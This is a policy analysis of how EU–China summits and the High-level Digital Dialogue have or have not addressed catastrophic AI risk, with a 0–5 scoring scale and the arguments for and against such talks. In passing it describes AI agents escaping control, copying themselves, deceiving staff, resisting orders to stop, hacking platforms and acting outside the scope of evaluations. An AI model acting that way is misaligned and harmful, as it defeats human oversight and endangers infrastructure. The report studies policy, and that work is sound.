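# AI risk in EU–China summits and the EU–China High-level Digital Dialogue

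## How the EU and China hold official talks, and what counts as discussing AI risk

The European Union (EU), a bloc of 27 states, and China have had diplomatic relations since 1975. They now have more than 70 formats for consultation and dialogue, according to *China and the European Union*, an official overview by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Most deal with subjects such as trade, climate, energy and research. For about a decade, officials have also brought up artificial intelligence (AI), usually as an industry to develop or a technology to regulate. Over the same period, some researchers and governments began to worry that AI could kill people on a mass scale or escape human control. The evidence on whether EU–China talks ever covered that worry comes largely from documents, which are hard to interpret without knowing who attends the meetings, who writes them up, and what the European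 side has the authority to promise.

### Who meets whom

The EU–China summit is the highest level of official talks between the two sides. It began in 1998 and usually takes place every year. Two presidents represent the EU: the president of the European Council, where the heads of the national governments meet, and the president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. China's premier or president represents China. Premier Li Qiang, António Costa of the European Council and Ursula von der Leyen of the Commission co-chaired the 25th summit in Beijing on 24 July 2025. President Xi Jinping also met Costa and von der Leyen.

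Beneath the summit come the high-level dialogues, each with its own subject and its own pair of chairs. Four of them matter here.

| Dialogue | First held | A recent session and its chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Economic and Trade | 2008 | September 2023, Beijing: Commission Executive Vice-President Valdis Dombrovskis and Vice-Premier He Lifeng |
| Strategic (foreign and security policy) | 2010 | July 2025, Brussels: High Representative Kaja Kallas, the EU's top diplomat, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi |
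| Digital | 2020 | September 2023, Beijing: Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing |
| Environment and Climate | 2021 | July 2025, Beijing: Commission Executive Vice-President Teresa Ribera and Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang |

The dialogues help prepare the summit. The main ones usually take place before the leaders meet, according to the *Basic Framework for Relations* from the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic arm. Autumn 2023 followed this pattern. *The EU's agenda on China for the months ahead*, from the Berlin China think tank MERICS, lists the digital dialogue on 18 September, the economic one on 25 September and a strategic one planned for mid-October, all ahead of a summit at the end of the year. Leaders can still raise a subject that the dialogues did not cover, but subjects normally come up in the dialogues first.

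Some dialogues meet much more often than others. The Chinese ministry traces both the digital dialogue and the climate dialogue to the same video meeting of leaders in September 2020. By July 2025 the climate dialogue had met six times and the digital one twice. Bermingham (2026), in *Have trade tensions scuppered EU-China talks ahead of tough Brussels decisions?*, reported that a third digital session, due in Beijing on 23 June 2026, did not go ahead and had no new date.

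Officials below ministerial rank have their own channel on information and communication technology (ICT). The EEAS's *Digital Policies* describes it as an annual dialogue, running since 2009, between the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It had evidently lapsed, because the two sides agreed to resume it in September 2023, according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. If ministers ever wanted technical staff to compare methods for testing dangerous AI models, the ICT dialogue would be the obvious place. The EU and China also have a Cyber Taskforce, which dates from 2012.

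The newest format, the Trade and Investment Consultations, is about commerce. Ministers opened the consultations in Brussels in June 2026 and agreed on working groups for trade imbalances, export controls, intellectual property and reform of the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to the Emirati news agency WAM's *Record €360 billion Chinese trade surplus on the EU-China negotiating table* (2026). They met again in Beijing on 8–9 October.

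### Joint statements and readouts

A joint statement is a text that both sides negotiate, approve and publish. A readout is one side's account of a meeting, and the other side has no say in it. The October 2026 trade talks produced examples of both.

Xinhua published the joint statement in China, in *中欧贸易投资磋商机制第二次例会联合声明* (2026), and the Commission published it in Europe. On hybrid cars, one of the most contentious subjects, the two sides agreed to state only that they had reached an understanding on trade that complies with WTO rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-China trade talks grapple with tariffs, rare earths, and export controls* (2026). Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the understanding would restrain Chinese exports and could cut them by more than half, a figure that does not appear in the agreed text, according to star.gr's *Συμφωνία ΕΕ- Κίνας* (2026). A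 Chinese commerce ministry official instead emphasized the promise to handle "each other's concerns in a balanced manner", according to People's Daily's *China, EU reaffirm stable, balanced ties as key trading partners* (2026).

The two accounts may differ without either side having lied. Šefčovič had to justify the result to 27 governments and presumably wanted a number, while Beijing had little reason to publicize a cut in its own exports. Readouts often differ for such reasons. Each side writes for its own public, gives most space to what its own representative said, and can leave out unwelcome remarks by the other side.

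The EU and Chinese accounts of the strategic dialogue of 2 July 2025 also give different impressions of the meeting's purpose, though the contrast is milder. The EEAS's *China* (2025) says Kallas pressed for concrete steps to rebalance trade and for more reciprocity, meaning that European firms should get access in China comparable to what Chinese firms get in Europe. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the European Union Hold the 13th Round of High-level Strategic* (2025) begins with Wang Yi's remarks on the 50th anniversary of relations and the many difficulties they had come through.

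The Chinese and EU accounts differ even on the order of events. The Chinese ministry says the leaders decided to create the digital dialogue at their video meeting in September 2020, but the European Commission's release *EU-China* (2020) describes the dialogue's first session as preparation for that meeting.

Some readout phrases also have meanings that outsiders would miss. For example, readouts from Britain's talks with China in 2023 called on the two countries to respect each other and "properly handle differences", which MERICS reads as code for avoiding controversial topics.

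A joint statement is therefore much better evidence that both governments accept a point than a readout is. Summit statements also set the agenda for cooperation, but they have become rare. According to the EEAS, the July 2025 climate text was the first statement the two sides had adopted at a summit in the 2020s. For most of the years in which people have worried about extreme AI risk, the evidence from summits and digital dialogues consists mainly of readouts, so a claim about what "the EU and China" discussed needs checking against both sides' readouts.

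### Partner, competitor, rival

EU officials describe China with a formula from the European Commission's *EU-China* (2019), a strategy paper written jointly with the High Representative and published in March of that year. The paper describes China as four things at once, in different policy areas: a "cooperation partner" where aims align, a "negotiating partner" where the EU must find a balance of interests, an "economic competitor" in the race for technological leadership, and a "systemic rival" with a different model of governance. People usually combine the first two and speak of partner, competitor and rival. The day after the paper was published, Beijing called for an "unbiased" approach, according to state broadcaster CGTN's *Beijing urges 'unbiased' approach after EU report calls China 'strategic competitor'*. The EU's ambassador to China, Jorge Toledo, was still using the three-part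 version in Beijing in May 2026, as The Brussels Times reported.

AI has no clear place in the formula. In 2019 the Commission treated climate change as an area for cooperation and placed AI in the chapter on strengthening Europe's own competitiveness. Extreme AI risk could plausibly go under any of the three headings. Like climate change, it involves harm that crosses borders, but the two economies also compete over the know-how involved, and some of that know-how has military uses.

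The paper also recommends that the EU link different policy areas to gain leverage. Under that approach, a commissioner has no particular duty to keep AI safety talks separate from a dispute over market access, and might even see a reason to combine them.

### What the Commission can speak for

EU representatives can raise almost any subject with China, but they can make commitments on fewer. They can commit to most on trade, because the EU treaties give the Union exclusive power over trade policy. The Commission negotiates for all 27 states on a mandate from their ministers, and the governments keep close control. Von der Leyen was to take the results of the October 2026 talks to the European Council for a final decision, star.gr reported. The leaders' draft conclusions would have the Commission keep talking to Beijing while making full use of its trade defences, according to The Business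 Times' *EU leaders kick off summit with wrangles over high energy prices* (2026).

Member states' authorities are directly involved when goods have military uses. In the October joint statement, the EU side offered to ease certain priority export licences for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, but only by working with those authorities.

The EU has even less authority over national security, which Article 4 of the Treaty on European Union leaves as the sole responsibility of each member state. Armed forces and intelligence services answer to national governments, and those governments normally have to agree unanimously before the EU can take a common position on foreign and security policy. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, likewise exempts systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.

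This means the Commission can address only part of extreme AI risk. It can speak with authority about what companies must do before and after they release a powerful model. caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, pointed out in September 2026 that EU law obliges firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of a model. She could explain those duties to a Chinese vice-premier and ask what China requires of its own developers, but she could not promise anything about AI in French nuclear forces or share what German intelligence knows about a terrorist group's use of chatbots. Cyberattacks fall in between, because the EEAS and the Commission co-chair the Cyber Taskforce with China, but national agencies hold much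 of the knowledge about who attacked whom.

If an EU–China text doesn't mention military AI, quite possibly nobody in the room had a mandate to discuss it, so the omission is weak evidence that Europeans don't care about it. Even on AI in general, the EU's national leaders did not hold an in-depth discussion as a group until an informal meeting in Dublin in late 2026, where the speakers included the AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They plan to return to the subject in February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Commissioners who travelled to Beijing before the Dublin meeting had legislation to explain, but probably had little agreed position from the leaders on the largest risks.

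### What extreme AI risk means

Extreme AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass casualties or harms a whole society because people misuse it or lose control of it. Many writers call this catastrophic risk.

An example of misuse would be a small group with a grudge and no laboratory training using an AI model to make and release a biological weapon. The model could help them choose a pathogen, obtain or build it, work out why the first batch failed, and spread it. Lack of that expertise used to stop such groups. An attack on hospitals and power grids with AI-written malware would also count if it did enough damage.

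People can lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. For example, a company could set thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) to work on its computers. The agents could copy themselves to outside machines, hide this from the staff, and keep running after the company orders them to stop. By the time anyone noticed, the only way to remove them would be to switch off networks that whole countries depend on.

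Nothing on that scale has happened, but EU officials have started to talk publicly about smaller events of the second kind. According to mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա* (2026), Virkkunen told a conference in Brussels in September 2026 that AI agents had escaped their environment, planted malicious code and deceived people over the summer. She wanted international agreements on AI safety and security in response.

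The definition excludes job losses, biased algorithms, breaches of privacy and unsafe consumer products. Officials can discuss these at length without mentioning mass death or loss of control, so counting them as "AI risk" would make the talks look further along than they are. The excluded problems may well do more harm in the next few years than anything in the two scenarios.

### A scale from 0 to 5

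The scale below is this report's own, and neither government uses it. The sample sentences are fictitious.

| Level | What the published texts contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on AI | "The two sides discussed electric cars, rare earths and visas." |
| 1 | AI as a field of cooperation or trade | "The two sides will expand joint research on AI and smart cities." |
| 2 | An exchange about AI rules | "The Commission explained the AI Act, and China presented its rules for chatbots." |
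| 3 | Extreme risk, raised by one side | In the EU readout only: "The Vice-President warned that AI could help terrorists make a pathogen." |
| 4 | Extreme risk, in both sides' accounts | In both readouts: "The two sides discussed the danger that people lose control of advanced AI." |
| 5 | A joint commitment or standing channel on extreme risk | In a joint statement: "The two sides will set up a yearly working group on loss of control over AI." |

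A meeting gets the highest level that its texts support. A readout from one side alone supports level 3 at most, even if it describes a shared concern, because the other side has not confirmed it. A joint statement that names an extreme risk gets at least level 4, because both governments approved the wording. Level 5 requires a commitment on extreme risk, so a joint fund for AI research would still count as level 1.

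Words like "safe", "ethical" and "trustworthy" do not raise a discussion above level 2, because diplomats attach them to every kind of AI policy. This rule is a little harsh on a Commission briefing about the AI Act. The Act places extra duties on the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as having "systemic risk", and the briefing may well have covered them. Without a sentence stating that it did, the briefing stays at level 2.

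The October 2026 trade statement scores 0. HK01's *中歐貿易投資磋商 聯合聲明列16點共識 就混能車貿易達成諒解*, from a Hong Kong news site, reproduces all 16 agreed points, and AI is not among them. In the tenth, the two sides agree to discuss "future-oriented" cooperation, which is too vague to count. EU–China diplomacy can reach the top of the scale, as it has on climate change, where the two sides have both a joint statement from their leaders and an active high-level dialogue.

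The scale measures what governments chose to publish. Officials may have said much more in private, so each score is a minimum. The scale also doesn't measure usefulness, because a long exchange on testing rules at level 2 could do more good than a level 5 working group that never meets.

The scale also leaves out unofficial channels, where people talk without authority to commit their governments. In September 2026, advisory bodies from both sides met in Hangzhou for the 21st EU–China Round Table. According to 王 (2026), in *China und EU streben nach stärker gesicherter Technologieentwicklung*, participants called for closer cooperation because no country could manage the risks of AI alone. Much of the discussion concerned jobs. Miao Wei, who sits on a committee of China's top political advisory body, came closer to discussing extreme risk when he called for more research on AI safety and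 for technology that is easier to control. If a vice-premier had said this in an official readout, the choice between a 2 and a 3 would have been close. The stricter score is 2, because "easier to control" could equally refer to ordinary machines such as factory robots.

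## The case for discussing AI risk between Brussels and Beijing

People want the EU and China to talk about AI for two different reasons. Some Europeans want to prevent disasters. Chinese officials, and many business people on both sides, mostly hope that AI can be an area of cooperation while trade in goods goes badly. The two groups attend the same conferences and both talk about "dialogue" and "governance", so it is easy to mistake them for one group.

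### The European case: preventing harm

The risk case has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders.
2. Chinese developers build models that could cause such harms.
3. Rules against these harms won't work without China.
4. Europe and China share an interest in avoiding them, however much they disagree about values.

The conclusion is that the EU should raise the risks with Beijing directly. Most advocates defend only one or two steps in this argument, and several have Washington in mind, so applying their arguments to the EU takes some extrapolation.

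The claim that harms cross borders has the best support. At the Hangzhou Round Table, the Portuguese business representative Vasco De Mello said that closing borders wouldn't keep the risks out because data flows across them, as 王 reported. There were examples in the summer of 2026. A swarm of OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI's agents also got into an Australian government data portal. None of these incidents came close to causing mass casualties, and most of the models known to be responsible were American, so they are a better reason to talk to American AI companies than to Beijing. For biological weapons, the claim hardly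 needs evidence, because an infectious disease would spread across borders whoever released it.

In *China is scared of AI*, a New York Times essay, Chan (2026) writes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot have models nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. He thinks these models "likely" pose many of the same risks, including helping terrorists mount cyberattacks or design biological weapons. The German Marshall Fund includes at least one Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi-K3, among those that acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations.

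Outsiders can say only that the premise is likely, because few developers publish the evidence needed to confirm it. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). European officials could ask about the other five in Beijing.

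The third premise is too strong. A more defensible version would be that rules without China leave a large gap. Chan argues that American companies can't slow down unless China goes along, but the Korea Times piece counters that the fiercest pressure on those companies comes from one another. Europe can also do plenty without Chinese consent. It can make hospitals fix their software, require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders, and apply the AI Act to Chinese developers that sell in Europe. But it can't, on its own, stop someone outside Europe from misusing a Chinese model with weak safeguards.

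Advocates disagree most about the shared interest. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, holds that the major powers are beginning to agree on the most catastrophic risks. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* bases the same hope on self-preservation, since no responsible country wants a catastrophe. There are also Chinese experts to talk to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's new AI safety body, CnAISDA, had raised the standing of people who "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risk.

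Chan is more doubtful, saying that Chinese policymakers regard runaway self-improvement by AI as a long way off and worry more about deepfakes of political leaders, chatbots that depart from the official line on Taiwan, and users who become dependent on chatbots. Tom Abram told ISDP (2026), a Stockholm institute, that China regulates AI primarily to keep society stable and the Communist Party in control of information. A Chinese official who agrees that "AI safety" matters may therefore be thinking of censorship, although Abram also saw growing concern about safe and controllable AI.

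Still, the case for talks requires only some overlap between the two sides' concerns, which seems most likely on cyberattacks and runaway agents. Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI must always stay under human control, and Chan sees limited signs that Beijing is taking large-scale threats, including cybersecurity threats, more seriously.

Chinese and European experts have already found common ground on a related subject, AI and international security. They met four times in 2024 and 2025, and CISS, a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, set out what they agreed in *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In one scenario they discussed, a military AI system misidentified a civilian ship and a maritime incident escalated. The participants agreed on a list of dangers, such as overreliance on AI recommendations and decisions made too fast for human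 judgment. Differences in values did not prevent this agreement, but most of the list concerns military AI, on which the Commission has little authority to negotiate.

Even if all four premises hold, the EU could leave the subject to Washington or the United Nations. The case for raising it directly with Beijing comes mainly from people who don't hold EU office. Max Stauffer, who runs the Simon Institute, a Swiss think tank, has made one of the most specific proposals, which is for China and Europe to exchange data on AI-enabled cyberattacks and on incidents involving groups of AI agents, according to China Economic Net's *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026). Charles Michel, president of the European Council until 2024, called for "multilateral and bilateral frameworks" in which the EU and China could "reduce risks and manage competition", in China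 Daily's *Collaboration seen as key to shaping the future of AI* (2026). *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) makes a similar case to the British government, calling AI safety one of the few openings for cooperation with Beijing.

China Economic Net and China Daily are Chinese state media. Their quotations may well be accurate, but their editors have little reason to interview a European who thinks such talks are pointless. Michel also now teaches at CEIBS, the Shanghai business school that the EU and the Chinese government co-founded, and he was speaking at its forum.

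Serving EU leaders do talk about the dangers of AI. Von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in September 2026, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). CaleaEuropeana.ro's *Von der Leyen* reported that, before the Dublin meeting in November, she said leaders would discuss the possibility of AI escaping control. Accepting that a risk exists does not amount to wanting to negotiate about it with China, though Věra Jourová did at least discuss AI in Beijing in 2023.

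### The Chinese case: steadying the relationship

Cai Run, China's ambassador to the EU, presents AI as an opportunity. In an interview republished by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China’s 15th Five-Year Plan Opens a New Chapter of China-EU Cooperation* (2026), he calls AI a key area for growth, in which Chinese technology and large-scale applications could complement European design and regulation. In *Seizing Opportunities for Cooperation to Deepen China–EU Partnership* (2026), an opinion piece for the Brussels outlet EUobserver, he invites Europeans to turn from protectionism to the Chinese market, and mentions AI only as a field in which China is at the forefront. Neither text mentions any danger from AI.

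At a conference in Lisbon in November 2025, officials, business leaders and academics argued that AI and digital services could stabilise EU–China relations while politics hurt goods trade, according to Caixin Global's *AI and Data Offer China, EU Space to Cooperate* (2025). The speakers included Zhu Guangyao of China's Ministry of Commerce. Xi Jinping had offered EU leaders cooperation on AI that July.

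*AI provides potential problem-solving synergy* (Lu, 2025) makes the case much more fully. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, wrote it for a think tank run by the state newspaper China Daily. He proposes a regular high-level dialogue on AI governance with a joint task force, more closely aligned technical standards, coordinated positions at the UN and G20, and shared research platforms for companies. He also concedes that Europeans have reasons to hesitate, including doubts about what DeepSeek does with personal data and concern that Chinese models carry values at odds with EU norms.

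Some Europeans make much the same case. Jens Eskelund, who has led the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, warns in Beijing Review's *Why EU-China Must Team Up on AI Governance* (2026) that two sets of AI standards would raise companies' costs. The former Danish deputy speaker Jeppe Søe would start with practical projects in health care and climate, according to Beijing Review's *Why China and Europe Must Collaborate on AI* (2026). Beijing Review is a state magazine too, but European exporters would probably make Eskelund's argument anywhere.

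The case is weakest in assuming that AI is less contentious than trade. In The Straits Times' *China, EU turn to dialogue in pragmatic bid to manage deepening tensions*, Wang Yiwei, a former Chinese diplomat at Renmin University, counts AI among the "geopolitically sensitive" export-control issues that will take many rounds of negotiation. He calls the interests in such disputes "highly zero-sum".

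The timing of one of Cai's speeches also illustrates the difficulty. He called for deeper collaboration on AI at a forum in Brussels on 24 June 2026, according to *Shaping the future* (2026), an account by the organiser, CEIBS. The official digital dialogue planned for the previous day in Beijing had not taken place.

### Where the two cases conflict

| | Risk case | Cooperation case |
|---|---|---|
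| Main aim | Prevent large-scale harm | Steady relations, expand business, and give China more say over global rules |
| Typical request | Data on AI incidents | Common standards, easier data flows, joint projects |
| Trade disputes | Keep AI safety talks separate from them | Use AI cooperation to soften them |
| Chinese open-weight models | A possible tool for attackers | A product for Europe to adopt |

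The last row is probably the hardest to reconcile. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't cut off a user who turns out to be a terrorist. According to China Economic Net, the British computer scientist Wendy Hall sees these models as a way for Europe to rely less on American technology and avoid restrictions that Washington might impose. A commissioner who asked Beijing for tighter controls on open-weight releases would be asking it to restrict models that advocates of cooperation want Europeans to use.

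Beijing also has reasons of status to talk to Brussels. CEIBS president Wang Hong argues that China and Europe share an interest in preventing any single technological power from defining the rules for AI. Lu wants the two sides to oppose "hegemonic rule-setting", by which he means American rules. Beijing is also proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization. A high-level dialogue with Brussels would help with all this even if the two sides never discussed pathogens.

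Beijing also has a reason to be wary of talks that deal only with AI's dangers. Before the 2026 US–China talks, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety discussions could become another way to contain Chinese technology, The Korea Times reported. European officials might confirm that suspicion if they attach AI safety to a list of trade complaints.

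The two cases partly overlap. Lu suggests a jointly supported centre to test models for security weaknesses and give early warning of misuse, which an advocate of the risk case could accept almost unchanged. He also wants common methods for testing and evaluation. But he presents these partly as a way to reduce compliance costs for business, and he lists the centre last, after the company research platforms.

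### Few frontier developers to bind

Europe has little frontier AI to restrain. Hall says Britain and many other European countries lack domestic frontier models and depend heavily on American ones. A promotional release from CEIBS likewise credits Europe with regulation, the United States with frontier investment, and China with large-scale application and open-source models. France has Mistral, but one company gives Brussels little to bargain with. In talks on a mutual slowdown, Washington and Beijing could each offer to hold back several leading developers. In September 2026, those two governments also agreed to set up their own channel for AI incidents.

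One reply is that Europe could help others check that promises are kept. CFG, a European think tank, proposes that Europe develop verification technology, such as hardware tracking, and provide it as an international broker. The idea is attractive, but it would work only if Beijing regarded the EU as reasonably neutral. Lu, who is friendlier to Europe than most, describes it as torn between strategic autonomy and reliance on the United States for security. CFG also recommends building a coalition with Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India, which European governments could do without any bilateral channel to China.

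Some useful exchanges don't require frontier developers. Stauffer's proposal needs only countries that suffer incidents and are willing to share what they learned. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents broke into American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the attack wasn't deliberate. The same problem would arise if a Chinese company's agents shut down the port of Rotterdam. Dutch officials would urgently want to know whether Beijing had ordered it, even though the Netherlands has no rival to DeepSeek.

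Europe's shortage of AI developers is a serious objection to an EU–China agreement on slowing AI down. It is a much weaker objection to exchanging warnings and test results, though national agencies would have to supply much of the European information.

### Talk in place of action

The other worry is that a dialogue would give both sides something to announce without changing anything. Toledo, the EU's ambassador in Beijing, made the general point that "dialogue remains necessary, but dialogue alone is not enough" (*EU warns China dialogue is vital but not enough on key divisions*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Wang Yiwei praised the new trade consultations for letting the two sides "exchange space for time", meaning that they can manage immediate tensions while they wait for better conditions. That may be sensible in a tariff dispute, but it is less reassuring if AI models become much more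 dangerous during the wait.

Past talks give the sceptics some support. The four China–Europe expert dialogues ended with a recommendation for regular further dialogue, with defence and foreign-policy representatives as observers. France and China issued a joint statement on AI governance in May 2024, "based on the principle of AI for the common good", as MERICS notes. Few would object to that principle, and it commits neither country to much.

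Advocates mostly respond by setting modest goals for the talks. The German Marshall Fund analyst Dylan Welch, writing about Washington and Beijing, concedes that earlier talks brought little but frustration, but says that low expectations shouldn't mean having none. MERICS thinks the chance to learn and stay informed justifies continued engagement with China. The Korea Times piece calls only for enough visibility for each side to know what the other fears and how it is responding, not for trust or a package deal.

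These modest aims make failure easier to recognise. After two or three meetings, European officials could check whether they had received a test result, an incident report or the name of someone to call, and end the talks if they hadn't. The talks would do little harm unless the Commission made concessions to keep them going, such as delaying a trade measure or going easy on a Chinese developer. The Korea Times piece tries to rule this out by keeping safety separate from economic rivalry, but supporters of the cooperation case can't easily accept that separation, because they want AI talks in order to ease the trade dispute.

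## The case for putting reciprocity and security first

Most people who want the EU and China to discuss AI risk would keep those talks separate from the trade dispute. Two groups of critics disagree. Those who put reciprocity first point to a long record of talks that ended in promises, and would open no new subject until Beijing delivers on market access and data. Those who put security first would refuse to discuss AI even then, because they think joint work on it would harm Europe whether or not China kept its promises.

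### Results before new topics

EU officials have complained for years that talking to China changes too little. In 2023 Jorge Toledo, the EU's ambassador to China, told a forum in Beijing that he was "sorry to say" economic talks had made no substantial progress, according to the South China Morning Post's *EU ambassador to China regrets lack of trade progress*.

Toledo returned to the subject in May 2025, noting in *Opening speech by EU Ambassador Jorge Toledo* that the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China had listed 947 market-access problems in 2022 and 1,058 in 2024. He added that China's economy grew by 40% between 2017 and 2024 while EU exports to China fell by 30%, which had happened in no other market. He called on both sides to "go beyond mere dialogue". A count of problems is a crude measure, since one closed procurement market can cost exporters more than fifty labelling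 rules do. Still, the list grew during years when commissioners were going to Beijing for digital and economic dialogues.

By May 2026 the trade figures had got worse. Erik Kurzweil, who runs the EEAS's Asia-Pacific department, said in *Keynote speech at the Conference on EU-China relations* that the EU's exports to China fell 6.5% in 2025 to €200 billion, while its imports rose 6.4% to €560 billion. He told his audience in Beijing that "we are all repeating speaking points" and that engagement "must be reciprocal". The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *EU-China dialogue on digital issues postponed* quotes Joanna Szychowska, the EU's director for trade with Asia, making a similar point a month later: "Engagement remains our preference, but it must produce results".

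These officials were talking about trade. The first argument for making AI wait too is that meeting time is limited. A commissioner who flies to Beijing gets a few hours with a vice-premier and already has many issues to raise. Toledo (2026), in *Opening Speech by European Union Ambassador to China Mr Jorge Toledo*, named seven European concerns on which the relationship depends, from subsidies and raw materials to Russia's war against Ukraine, and AI was not among them. Any time spent on AI risks such as engineered pathogens would leave less for those seven.

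The EU also has leverage, because Chinese officials and scholars want a dialogue on AI, partly for the status it would bring. The EU could, for example, agree to a yearly AI meeting only if China eases its rules for European companies that need to send data out of the country. If it grants the meeting first, it gives up that leverage without solving the data problem.

The most serious argument is that Europeans have little reason to rely on Chinese promises they can't check if China doesn't keep the ones they can. A European exporter finds out within weeks whether Chinese customs officers have stopped asking for an extra certificate, but nobody in Brussels would find out whether a developer in Shenzhen had tested its AI model for biological-weapons risks, as its government had promised.

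The trade talks of October 2026 partly fit the pattern. The two sides agreed to "explore" lower tariffs on some goods, to keep talking about medical devices and to meet again in January and March 2027, The Brussels Times reported. Other points were firmer, such as a fast track for rare-earth export licences and advance warning before either government puts a company on an export-control list. The joint statement does not mention AI, but a Chinese commerce ministry official said afterwards that both sides saw "considerable potential for cooperation" in AI, new energy and services, according to Global Times' *China, EU demonstrate willingness and wisdom to resolve trade differences through dialogue*. Someone who puts reciprocity first would see this as a familiar move, with China promoting the next field of cooperation while the old disputes are still open.

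### Would waiting work?

Neither the officials who demand results nor the European Chamber, which compiles the list of market-access problems, has said that new subjects must wait. The Chamber has as much reason as anyone to be impatient, but it responded to slow progress by supporting more meetings. Before the July 2025 summit, its *Statement on the Forthcoming EU-China Summit* (2025) welcomed the meeting because it kept open the possibility of working-level talks, where companies might see more concrete progress. Afterwards, its *Statement on the 25th EU-China Summit* (2025) judged that the summit had exceeded expectations and asked for further talks, including technical ones. The Chamber had business problems in mind, so it can't be counted as a supporter of AI talks.

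The EU already exempts climate from the rule that reciprocity comes first. In his speech, Kurzweil set the goals of rebalancing trade and speeding up cooperation on climate, and he did not make the second depend on the first. Five days earlier, the EU had launched a coalition on carbon markets with China and Brazil. It does not seem to have required China to buy more European medical devices before joining.

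The dispute is partly about whether AI risk resembles climate change. Both could hurt Europeans whatever happens to the trade balance, and if the purpose of talks is to prevent a disaster in Europe, withholding them harms Europe too. But outsiders can estimate China's emissions from satellites and energy statistics, and they have no equally good sources for AI. China also earns a lot from solar panels and electric cars, which gives it a commercial reason to cooperate on climate that it lacks on AI safety.

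Defenders of AI talks also appeal to arms control, which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated while they were enemies. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration. Moscow rejected the resulting trade agreement in January 1975, but this linkage did not stop the arms talks, and the two governments signed the SALT II treaty in 1979. The treaty then stalled in the Senate after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, which shows that rivals can keep talks on a dangerous subject separate from their other disputes for a while, but a serious enough dispute can still make those talks fail.

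Arms control also offers a partial answer on credibility. American negotiators did not have to trust Soviet promises about missile silos, because satellites could photograph the silos. Until something similar exists for AI, the reciprocity camp is right to doubt a promise to slow down or to test. The doubt matters much less for a promise to warn of cyberattacks, because Europe would be no worse off than before if China sent no warnings.

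The leverage argument looks weaker. Beijing itself called off the digital dialogue planned for June 2026, which suggests it wouldn't concede much to have one. It can also get much of the prestige elsewhere. In July 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, visited Denmark, Sweden, Finland and Norway, and by Beijing's account all four agreed to strengthen dialogue with China on global AI governance (Global Times, *China, Nordic countries agree to strengthen dialogue on global AI governance*, 2026). All but Norway are EU members. A boycott by the Commission wouldn't deprive Beijing of much if it can hold the same talks with member governments.

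The EU could answer these objections by insisting on reciprocity only within the AI talks, giving one account of a serious incident for each one it receives. That would protect Europe from one-sided disclosure without making pandemic prevention depend on trade issues such as cosmetics sales.

### The security case

People who put security first worry about the effects of a successful dialogue. Their argument has three parts, and the part about leaks depends on how safety work is done.

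To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, European and Chinese scientists would need questions about the steps at which untrained people usually fail, along with the correct answers. A good set of such questions and answers is close to a guide for getting past those steps. A cyber test that contains weaknesses in real software has the same problem. Sharing methods for controlling models can also give away knowledge of commercial or military value. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method then helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. If a Chinese laboratory learned a better way to make AI agents obey instructions, its agents would be safer but also more useful to the Chinese military. The Commission put AI on a short list of technologies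 with the most sensitive leakage risks in October 2023, about two weeks after its vice-president had discussed AI in Beijing.

The second part concerns surveillance. Chinese police use AI to watch and sort people, and Věra Jourová cited a UN report on Xinjiang when she was in Beijing in 2023. A joint text about "people-centred" AI would let Chinese officials quote the EU as a partner in responsible AI while this surveillance continued. The Nordic visit shows how easily China can claim such an endorsement. Global Times reported a Chinese foreign ministry announcement that the four countries "appreciated" Chinese principles such as "AI for good". The Nordic ministers may have been much less enthusiastic, but the phrase was circulating within a day of Wang's departure.

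The third argument is that allies might share less with the EU, which would then know less about the risks it wanted to discuss. Under the AI Act, American developers must give the Commission's AI Office information about their most capable models, including serious incidents. If they suspected that any of it could reach Beijing, they would probably tell the Office as little as the law allows. Governments that share intelligence with European capitals might also become more careful.

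Those who put reciprocity and security first therefore recommend that the EU write rules and do technical work with like-minded states, and meet China on AI only in bodies such as the United Nations, where the EU speaks as one of many and shares no secrets.

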